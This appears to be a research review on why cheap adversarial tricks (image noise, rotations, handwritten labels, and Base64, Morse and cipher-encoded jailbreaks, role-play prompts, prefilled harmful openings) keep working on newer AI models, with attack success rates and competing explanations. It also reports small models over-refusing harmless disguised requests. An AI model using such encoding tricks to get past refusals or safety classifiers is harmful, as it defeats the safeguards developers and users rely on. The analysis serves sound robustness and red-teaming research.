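# Why old adversarial tricks keep working against each new generation of AI models

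## What cheap perturbations are and what it means for one to keep working

A cheap perturbation is a change to an AI model's input that takes little skill and no access to the model's internals. Examples include rotating a photograph by a few degrees, adding random dots to it, sticking a written label on the object it shows, and typing a request in Morse code. People still recognise the photograph, and anyone who knows Morse can still read the request. The model may get the content wrong, or get it right and then do something its developer trained it not to do. Researchers described most of these tricks between 2013 and 2023, so developers of newer models have had years to prepare for them.

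The research began with changes that were hard to produce. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that an image classifier (a network that gives each picture a label) had labelled correctly, and computed a tiny change to each one that would make the label wrong. People could hardly see the changes, but in one set of photographs the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The team named such inputs adversarial examples. Computing them required access to the inside of the network, but some also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the weakness was not limited to one model. Random noise did much less damage. When it was heavy enough that people could hardly read a set of handwritten digits, about half of the labels were still right.

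### Four families of cheap change

Unlike computed noise, plain noise turns up everywhere. Dodge and Karam (2016) made this argument in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, then degraded 10,000 photographs to test four well-known networks. One network correctly labelled a clean picture of a Persian cat, but labelled it a toy poodle after a little blur and a chow-chow after a little noise. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested Google's commercial image-labelling service with noisy pictures. Its top label for a noisy teapot was "biology", and for a noisy airplane "bird". On average, they had to corrupt about 14% of a picture's pixel values before the service returned a completely different set of labels.

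Rotations and shifts are even simpler. A person can still recognize a teapot in a photograph rotated by twenty degrees, but a classifier may mistake it for something else. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to about a tenth of the picture's size. Within those limits, they cut a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 76% to 31%. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first noticing the weakness in 2015, on smaller and simpler pictures.

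Attacks that use misleading words came later, because they need a model that can read. In a typographic attack, someone puts written words into an image so that the model reports the words instead of the object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) introduced the attack in a study of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with text. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested the attack because he had noticed that the model was learning to read. In the best-known example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note on it saying "iPod". OpenAI's own account, *Multimodal neurons*, notes that the attack needs only pen and paper.

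Encodings and odd spellings do something similar to typed text. A user can ask for a pancake recipe in Morse code, in a letter-swapping cipher or in Base64 (a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits), and a capable model will often answer as if the request were in plain English. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) showed that encoding could also get OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to answer harmful requests that they refused in plain text. Users had already found their own versions, and the paper cites a social-media post from the same year that recommends Morse code against GPT-4. In a text-as-image request, a related trick, the user sends a picture of the words, which may avoid checks that cover only typed text.

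### How developers train and guard the models

Developers begin training a language model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Most of its abilities come from this stage, including some nobody set out to teach, such as reading Base64. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It also has a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers the language model can use.

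Safety training comes after pretraining. The developer shows the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it refuses such requests in ordinary use. This stage covers far less than pretraining does, as Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats. A model can therefore have skills that its safety training never covered.

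Many developers also run a safety classifier, a separate model or probe that screens inputs, reasoning or outputs for harmful content and can block a reply the main model would otherwise give. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

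### Three failures that look alike

These tricks cause quite different kinds of failure, though people tend to say that all of them "fool" the AI. The simplest kind is misperception, as when a model labels a picture of an airplane as a bird. This doesn't involve refusal, and it can happen without an attacker, for example when a lens is dirty or a phone is held at an angle.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to fulfil a request its developer trained it to refuse. It is almost the opposite of misperception, because the model has to read the disguised request correctly before it can comply. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish classic adversarial examples, which cause errors, from jailbreaks, which draw out abilities the developer meant to lock away. When they encoded harmful requests in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two OpenAI models they tested, mostly could not follow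 them and so produced almost nothing harmful. GPT-4 could follow them, and complied with about a third. Better perception should stop a model from mistaking airplanes for birds, but it made the Base64 attack possible.

A perturbation can also work because the safety classifier misses the input. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) gives an early, mild example. Perspective is a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, and adding a single full stop inside an insult ("st.upid") lowered one comment's score from 86% to 2%, though any human reader would still have taken offence. This is strictly also a case of misperception, but I treat it separately because retraining the main model does not fix a classifier that cannot read what the main model can. Wei and colleagues warn that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot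 flag a harmful request written in it.

In a system with both kinds of protection, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the classifier misses it. Reports that a trick "broke" a product are hard to interpret when they leave out which protections were on.

### Two senses of "still works"

People who say an old trick still works may mean that the exact old input succeeds, as when they feed the 2017 file of the noisy airplane to this year's model, or paste in a prompt from an old forum, and get the old result. Or they may mean that the same mechanism succeeds with a new input, such as new noise on a new picture or a different encoding of a different request.

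The exact old input is easy to test but also easy to defeat, since a developer can train on the published examples. The results of Wei and colleagues suggest that such training may give little protection against other attacks. One popular role-play prompt got GPT-4 to comply with 75% of their 32 test requests and Claude v1.3 with none. Evidence indicated that Anthropic had trained Claude against role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked on Claude. They also remark that the principles behind attacks on GPT-3 carried over to GPT-4 even where the prompts needed changing, so a test that only replayed the old prompts could have missed attacks that still worked in modified form.

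Persistence of the mechanism is the more important claim, but it is harder to pin down. If the mechanism is "unusual inputs confuse the model", it will always persist, because some unusual input will always work. The claim has content only when the mechanism is described narrowly enough for a test to show that the weakness has gone, as with Base64 requests or handwritten labels on household objects. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes Google's image service as more robust to perturbations than it had been a few years before, but shows that it still mislabelled rotated pictures. Whether that counts as the 2017 noise trick surviving depends on whether noise and rotation exploit the same weakness. Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network against small pixel changes gives it little protection against rotation, so the weaknesses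 are probably separate, and the rotation result is little evidence of whether noise still worked.

### What an attack success rate measures

Much of the evidence on whether a perturbation keeps working, in either sense, is reported as an attack success rate. This is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, as judged by a stated rule. The rate is very sensitive to how the tester sets up the test.

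Suppose a tester encodes ten requests and sends each one to a model once. The model refuses five, gives clear, usable answers to three, and gives muddled, useless replies to the other two, though they are on topic. A strict rule counts three successes and a lenient one counts five. If the tester instead sends every request five times and counts it as a success when any reply is usable, three more requests succeed, for a total of six. But suppose the model would have answered two of the original three successes in plain text anyway, because they were never really harmful. The tester throws those two out, which leaves four.

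| Set-up | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One try each, strict rule | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| One try each, lenient rule | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Five tries each, strict rule | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| One try each, strict rule, without the two harmless requests | 1 of 8 | about 13% |

The model and the trick are the same in every row.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) documents all of these problems in published studies. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and the models tested answered between 31% and 52% of the set without any attack. Another study reported 89% for its own method against 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 replies per request for its own method and allowed the rival only one. An automatic judge's errors can also make equally vulnerable models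 look different. In the paper's worked example, two models each give way half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Its mistakes lean in different directions for the two models, so on average it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Sources also disagree about what the success rate measures. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the proportion of attempts that succeed, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues argue that studies actually report the proportion of goals met, with any number of attempts at each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the standard warning that small tests leave wide margins of error. In the invented example, three successes in ten tries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

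Image results need the same care. Engstrom and colleagues counted a photograph as lost if any of 775 combinations of turn and shift produced a wrong label, so the drop in accuracy from 76% to 31% reflects an attacker who can try them all, rather than accidental camera movement. That 45-point drop corresponds to an attack success rate of about 59%, because the classifier originally labeled 76 of every 100 photographs correctly and the attack caused it to mislabel 45 of those.

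### Scale, repair or effort

One view is that old tricks should fade as models become larger and more capable, even if nobody works on fixing them, because such models perceive inputs more accurately and better recognize the purpose of a disguised request. Davies recalls in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), that people in the field once expected something like this. The view is more plausible for misperception than for jailbreaks, given what happened with Base64.

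Others hold that each model needs its own fixes, so whoever trains a model's successor has to find the same vulnerabilities and fix them again.

The UK AI Security Institute leans towards a third answer, that robustness depends on the effort a developer spends on defence, regardless of the model's size. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, finds that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Davies reads the same data as a weak positive trend. By contrast, expert attackers needed 10 minutes on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later, to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Both tests concerned biological misuse, where companies have invested most. A comparison of two systems cannot separate the effect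 of that investment from other changes between them.

The repair and effort answers could both be right, but they differ on whether a defence that took a lot of work on one model carries over to the next with little extra work. The scale answer is easier to test, because if it is right, failure rates will fall from small models to large ones even where nobody has trained against the trick.

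## Theories of why a known trick can survive retraining

Whether failure rates should fall as models grow depends on why a trick works, and researchers' explanations differ on how model size affects robustness. One implies that a more capable model will be easier to jailbreak with an old cipher, at least until someone retrains it. Another is a theorem that certain small models cannot be robust at all. Most explanations cover only some tricks, so several can be right at once.

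### Safety training covers fewer forms than pretraining

The best-known explanation of encoding tricks is what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. A model can apply skills from pretraining to an unusual form of input, but the refusal it learned in safety training does not carry over. GPT-4, for example, could follow instructions in Base64 but had probably never seen an example of refusing such instructions. Wei and colleagues inferred this from the models' behaviour because they could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude.

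The number of ways to disguise a request grows quickly when transformations can be combined. Suppose a model can read 20 simple transformations, such as reversed spelling or a letter-swapping cipher. A user can apply one alone, for 20 forms, or two different ones in a chosen order, for another 20 × 19 = 380. Safety training on each transformation by itself covers 20 of these 400 forms, or 5%. Ordered triples would add 6,840 more. No model could read all of these, but a more capable model can read more of them, so the number of forms to defend against grows with ability.

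Combinations seem to be harder to defend against. Base64 alone got GPT-4 to comply with about a third of the test requests, but the strongest combination of simple attacks Wei and colleagues tried raised that to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the mixture lies outside what safety training covered.

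If training on a handful of the 400 forms taught a model to ignore form altogether, the developer could skip the rest, and mismatched generalisation would stop being much of a problem. There is some evidence for this. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that training a model against one kind of attack gave limited protection against others, whereas training on a mixture protected it against every variant in a test with new requests and new attack methods. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) looks at models trained on trick questions, which teach a model to attend to meaning over wording, and works out when that habit should carry over to disguised harmful requests. Its mathematical guarantee requires the disguise to vary the text in ways that the trick questions also varied it, so it does not cover a truly unfamiliar cipher.

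Released models still seem to resist some kinds of jailbreak much better than others. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests covering model families including GPT and Grok, reports an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories, compared with 13.6 points in the paper's tests of unfamiliar inputs in general. It likens safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples but not the rule behind them.

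But when safety training fails to carry over to a new form of text, a model may refuse too much instead of complying. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets and sent four small open models both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the disguised text, it refused 99% of each. Qwen2.5-7B still distinguished between them much better, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. In two of the four models, the loss of distinction came mainly from the surrounding template, which introduced the text as encoded, and it appeared even when the letters were normal.

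Zhang and colleagues also tracked refusals through the stages of one published training recipe. The gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 points to 80 in plain text, and from 20 to 46 in disguised text. Training helped with both, but the gap for disguised requests stayed about 35 points smaller. This supports the core of mismatched generalisation, at least for small models, but it also shows that a developer cannot assume the failure will be a jailbreak.

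### A model must read a request before it can comply

An encoding trick needs two things to happen, and a newer model may change either:

P(success) = P(model reads the input) × P(model complies, given that it read it)

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases three generations of a model, and a tester sends each one the same 100 harmful requests in the same cipher.

| Generation | Requests it reads | Share of those it complies with | Successful attacks |
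|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Second | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Third | 90 | 10% | 9 |

The second generation is slightly better at refusing than the first, yet the attack succeeds more than five times as often, because the model reads six times as many requests. By the third generation the developer has trained it to refuse requests in this cipher, and successes fall back to nine. Had compliance stayed at 80%, there would have been 72. The first and third generations get the same score for opposite reasons, and the score alone cannot tell them apart. A tester could do so by sending harmless requests in the cipher, which the third generation would mostly answer and the first would not. (A safety classifier would add another factor to the product.)

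Real models show the first step of this pattern. Wei and colleagues tried the cipher ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and 62% of GPT-4's replies were neither refusals nor on-topic answers. They suggested that GPT-5 might read it reliably. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Across three models, success at decoding a question correlated strongly with doing the task correctly (r = 0.79). A cipher that failed on an old model can therefore start working on its successor, and a tester who had dropped it from the test set would miss this.

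Small models still get credit for refusing requests they cannot read. When Zhang and colleagues wrote requests in Unicode's mathematical bold letters, Mistral-7B refused all of them, harmful or harmless, because it could not read them. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that counted only refusals of harmful requests. None of the four models in the study could read Base64.

The formula is close to a definition, so no experiment could refute it for an attack that depends on reading. Experiments can test whether ability is what separates vulnerable models from resistant ones. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this within single models by taking answers from partway through a network's layers as well as from the end. In a model based on Llama 3, ability and vulnerability rose together with depth. In another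 model, jailbreaks already worked well at the earliest point tested and improved only a little as ability kept climbing. However, the attack in these tests was a computed string of characters, which a model does not have to decode as it would a cipher.

Typographic attacks fit the same pattern. A vision model has to be able to read the word "iPod" on an apple before the word can make it classify the apple as an iPod. Improving the model's reading could therefore make the attack stronger, until the model also learns that labels can be wrong.

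### Refusal can rest on the first few words

Wei and colleagues proposed a different cause, competing objectives, for jailbreaks that work without disguising the request. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harm, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. For example, a model that has begun its answer with cheerful agreement is unlikely to go on to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much refusal depends on the opening words of an answer in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

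A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training, and it answered 68.6% of them harmfully. The rate fell to 2.1% when they made every answer begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of an answer, and it apparently did, because the trained and untrained models made very different predictions for the first few tokens but similar ones after that. The safety-trained Llama 2 gave a harmful answer 42% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already in place, and 57% of the time when the first forty were.

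Training gives a model little practice at refusing once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway. A model that learns from rewards for its own answers also gets little practice, because once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer that it could learn to stop.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training adjusts the model on each token roughly in proportion to its error there. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, the error is 0.9. Refusals are predictable text, so once one has begun, the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.99. The error is then 0.01, ninety times smaller. More generally, they prove that if the model gives each later token a probability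 above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of those probabilities to changes in the model's parameters is at most a constant times √(2ε). In the two Llama models they measured, later tokens had probabilities nearer 0.5 than 1, so the real effect is weaker than the theorem suggests. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that this imbalance between early and later tokens arises with every common method of safety training, because they all work token by token.

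If so, a larger model with the same kind of training should take the same shortcut, and tricks that change how an answer begins should keep working on it. This may be part of why encodings work, since an encoded reply does not open with the familiar words of a refusal. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 complied 9% of the time, but when they also had it encode its reply, it complied 34% of the time.

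Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by further training Llama 2 on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, along with ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness. When an answer was made to begin with five harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 42% to under 3%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57% to 4.5%. The same training only about halved the success rate of attacks that add a computed string of characters to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4%, so those attacks must exploit something else as well.

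Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is the real issue. They found that a model could slip into a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal, because its most recent text influenced what it wrote next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the further a model gets into a harmful answer, the more clearly its internal state reflects the harm, provided researchers read that state at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The model has the information it needs to stop but does not use it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow refusal as normal in current models. It proposes training the model to assess the conversation before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. Scale alone would not produce this change.

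### Fragile patterns and shared weaknesses

An image classifier has no refusals to get around, so its errors need a different explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but that a small change to the image can reverse. The paper defines a feature as any measurement f(x) of a picture x, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst change allowed. Fragile features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so classifiers learn to use both robust and fragile features.

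The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers made a tiny computed change to each photograph so that a standard network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong. They trained fresh networks on these photographs and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When the wrong classes were picked at random, the networks got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, all photographs of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently indicated the wrong answer. The networks still got 43.7% right. They could only have learned this from the tiny changes, so those changes must have carried real information about the classes.

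This would explain why adversarial examples computed on one network also work on others, as Szegedy and colleagues had noticed. Networks that learn from similar pictures find similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. On this account, retraining on similar data brings the weakness back, and nothing in the training pushes a larger network to drop a pattern that improves its accuracy. It would count against the account if networks trained only for accuracy stopped sharing these weaknesses as they grew. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

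Whether a feature counts as fragile depends on which changes the attacker may make. The CIFAR-10 experiment used tiny pixel changes, and a pattern that survives those may not survive a rotation. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that protection against tiny pixel changes gives little protection against rotation, and vice versa. The experiment alone therefore does not explain why attacks using rotation or plain noise succeed.

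Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If an attacker nudges each of the 50 by 0.1, each nudge adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 0.5. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features at once. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training (training on attacked inputs paired with the right responses) reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and had to measure superposition indirectly.

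The two accounts may describe the same weakness. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, leaving fewer to pack together. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those. Superposition does not clearly predict how vulnerability changes with scale, since a larger network has more room for features but may also learn more of them.

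Vision-language models can inherit weaknesses more directly, because developers often reuse a vision encoder. Several models in the open LLaVA family, for example, use one from CLIP. If the encoder turns a noisy picture into misleading numbers, a new language model attached to it receives the same numbers as the old one. *VEAttack* (2025) computed image changes against an adversarially trained version of CLIP, and these cut the performance of models built on the standard version by 58.5% on average. Changes computed against standard CLIP did much less to models with robust encoders. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that differences in the encoder, the language model and the part that connects them all make it harder for attacks to transfer between models. Replacing the encoder may therefore remove a weakness that would survive a change of language model. Both papers study computed changes,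 which are more precise than tricks that take little effort.

Jailbreaks also transfer between models that resemble each other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and tried the results on 20 open models. They measured the internal similarity of two models by running 10,000 harmless prompts through both and checking whether the models placed the same prompts close together. For very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. For less similar models, it did so only sometimes. They then trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless questions. The imitators became more similar internally to the originals, and jailbreaks that worked on an imitator became more likely to work on its original.

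Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and do not succeed merely because safety training generalises poorly. Their evidence does not fully separate these explanations, because models that represent text in similar ways and go through similar safety training would probably end up with the same gaps in it. Training models to imitate the originals made the imitators better stand-ins for them, but left the originals unchanged. Under either explanation, the more a new version of a model resembles the old one internally, the more of its jailbreaks it should inherit.

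### A theorem that gives size a role

None of the explanations so far gives a reason to expect that size alone will help. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, do give one. Their theorem concerns a model's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small L is smooth, so no tiny change to a picture can move its output far. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions in each input and p the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a model that fits its training data closely must have

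L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the labels, meaning variation that can't be predicted from the inputs, and ε is how far the model's average squared training error falls below σ².

The result needs three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise. The parameters must not be enormous, and small changes in them must change the model's output only slightly. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates the condition as an upper bound of 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) on the chance that the function differs from its average by t or more, where c is a constant. In high dimensions that chance is tiny unless L is large.

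The proof supposes that the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. A smooth function stays near one value, so it is unlikely to match both labels, and its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

For a million pictures with 100 dimensions each, nd is 100 million. Ignoring the factor ε/σ, a model with one million parameters that fits the data must have an L of at least about 10. This minimum halves each time the number of parameters quadruples, and it falls to about 1 at 100 million parameters.

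Bubeck and Sellke applied this law to ImageNet in a calculation they call highly speculative. They guessed that its pictures have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, and concluded that a robust classifier might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Training a small network to imitate a large one would not get around the limit, because the small network would still need nearly as many parameters as the law requires. Stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the limit, because the law would no longer apply.

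The theorem is proved, so a counterexample would have to come from a case where its assumptions fail. It remains an open question how well those assumptions describe real data and real networks. Theorists are still working out how widely the theorem applies. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) studies another broad class of inputs.

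Even where it applies, the law only sets a minimum for L. A model that is too small must be fragile, but sufficient size doesn't guarantee robustness, so a developer may still have to train a large model for smoothness. The law also measures change as straight-line distance between inputs, which suits tiny pixel changes but not rotations or shifts. For example, if a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person sees the same picture, but the distance between the two versions is as large as it can be, so even a very smooth model may label them differently. The theorem applies even less to ciphers, because encoding a request replaces nearly every character, and the model fails by complying with the request, which the smoothness of a classifier does not address.

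## Experiments with rotated, noisy and mislabelled images

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem does not cover rotations or shifts, so only experiments can show whether they still cause errors in newer models. The experiments below test misperception, not jailbreaks.

### Small shifts and rotations

Researchers can test a vision-language model's stability by altering a picture and checking whether the model's answer to a question about it changes. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) did this with 27 altered copies of each picture. Eight were shifted sideways by up to 16 pixels, eight were cropped or padded at the edges by similar amounts, three were shrunk slightly, two were rotated by 30 degrees in one direction or the other, and six had a short red phrase added near the middle. The researchers turned off random sampling, so a changed answer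 had to come from the changed picture. In one case Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered that a photograph showed two monarch butterflies, but answered that it didn't when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left.

The main test used NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 simple questions about photographs. Across five open models, 4% to 9% of the alterations changed the answer. About a third of the pictures had at least one changed answer, ranging from 23% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 52% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

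A model can be stable on most pictures and very unstable on a few. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7% of the alterations changed the answer. If every picture were equally fragile and each alteration were an independent chance to fail, the share of pictures with at least one change would be

1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 86%

The changes were concentrated in 36% of the pictures, and the model's answers for the rest stayed the same under all 27 alterations. The pictures with changed answers were largely those the model was unsure about anyway. It correctly answered 88% of the questions where no alteration changed its answer, compared with 79% of all questions.

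Rotation was the most disruptive change for four of the five models. InternVL changed its answer for 12% of rotated pictures and 5% of shifted ones. Some of the changed answers are legitimate, because a squirrel climbing up a trunk may no longer be climbing up once the picture is turned. To allow for this, Rosenfeld and colleagues separated questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to questions about orientation changed more often, but many of the others changed too. The study counts any change of answer, including from wrong to right, so it measures instability rather than lost accuracy.

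The commercial models of the time were no steadier. Rosenfeld and colleagues gave 560 of the pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rotation changed 8% of each model's answers, and small shifts changed 8% of GPT-4o's and 7% of Gemini's. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the full set, the figures were 8% for rotation and 6% for shifts. These figures aren't comparable to the loss that Engstrom and colleagues measured, because that attack picked the worst combination of rotation and shift for each picture. But they do show that the weakness remained in 2025, even in models probably far larger than the open ones.

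A model that can handle a rotated picture may still not understand rotation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested this with 342 short character strings that stay legible upside down. The number 86, for example, reads 98 after a half turn. Seven of the nine small open models could read roughly 90% or more of the strings in either position. When the models were shown only the original and asked what it would read after a half turn, the best one got 6.14% right.

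Clearer instructions did not fix this. Typing the string instead of showing it did not fix it either, so the vision encoder can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues also examined the internal state of one of the models, Qwen3.5-VL-9B. While the model was working on the prediction, this state came close to its state when reading the rotated picture, yet its output still leaned towards the original string. This suggests (but does not prove) that such models learn to read each orientation separately, in which case they would do badly at orientations rare in their training pictures. The strings leave out any character that makes no sense upside down, so the results do not show how well a model reads an ordinary page scanned upside down.

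*RotBench* (2025) tested leading models on 350 photographs and found that they reliably recognised when pictures were upright or upside down, but had trouble identifying quarter turns. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task did not simply remove this weakness, because the model's performance swung back and forth between the two directions of quarter turn.

### Noise, blur and mirrored pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest recent test of everyday damage to pictures. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths, to pictures from two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly tests what a model sees, and MMMU-Pro tests professional-level knowledge and reasoning. The study covered 11 open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The table gives average losses for the nine models in the main comparison.

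| Alteration | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Left-right mirroring | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Top-bottom mirroring | 10.3 | 4.2 |

How bad a picture looks to a person poorly predicts how much it will hurt a model's performance. Severe darkening lowered scores on MMBench by only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered them by five times as much. Stronger glass blur sometimes did less harm than mild. The worst single setting, an artefact of resizing, lowered one model's score by 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this, that the cause is how vision encoders work. An encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, and an alteration that moves edges within a patch may produce something the encoder has never learned to interpret,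 whereas darkening leaves every edge in place.

The mirroring results probably overstate the problem. The benchmark kept the correct answers from the original images, so a model asked which animal is on the left loses a point for describing the mirrored picture accurately.

The smaller losses on MMMU-Pro are also less reassuring than they look, because models can answer many of its questions without the picture. Saxena and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the loss by the picture's total contribution:

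relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean picture − accuracy with altered picture) / (accuracy with clean picture − accuracy with no picture)

Including the picture raises scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Mirroring it top to bottom removes about 22% of that gain on MMBench (10.3 points) and about 35% on MMMU-Pro (4.2 points), even though the loss in points is less than half as large on MMMU-Pro.

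Model size made no consistent difference. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 4-billion-parameter model lost more than a tenth of its MMBench accuracy in 3.8% of the settings, the 8-billion model in 5.3%, and the 30-billion model in 3.8%. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is a weak test of scale. The InternVL3.5 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had losses that large in 9.8%, 8.3% and 9.0% of the settings. The gap between the families is larger than any gap within them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings from earlier benchmarks, including one of 84 CLIP models in which encoder design strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

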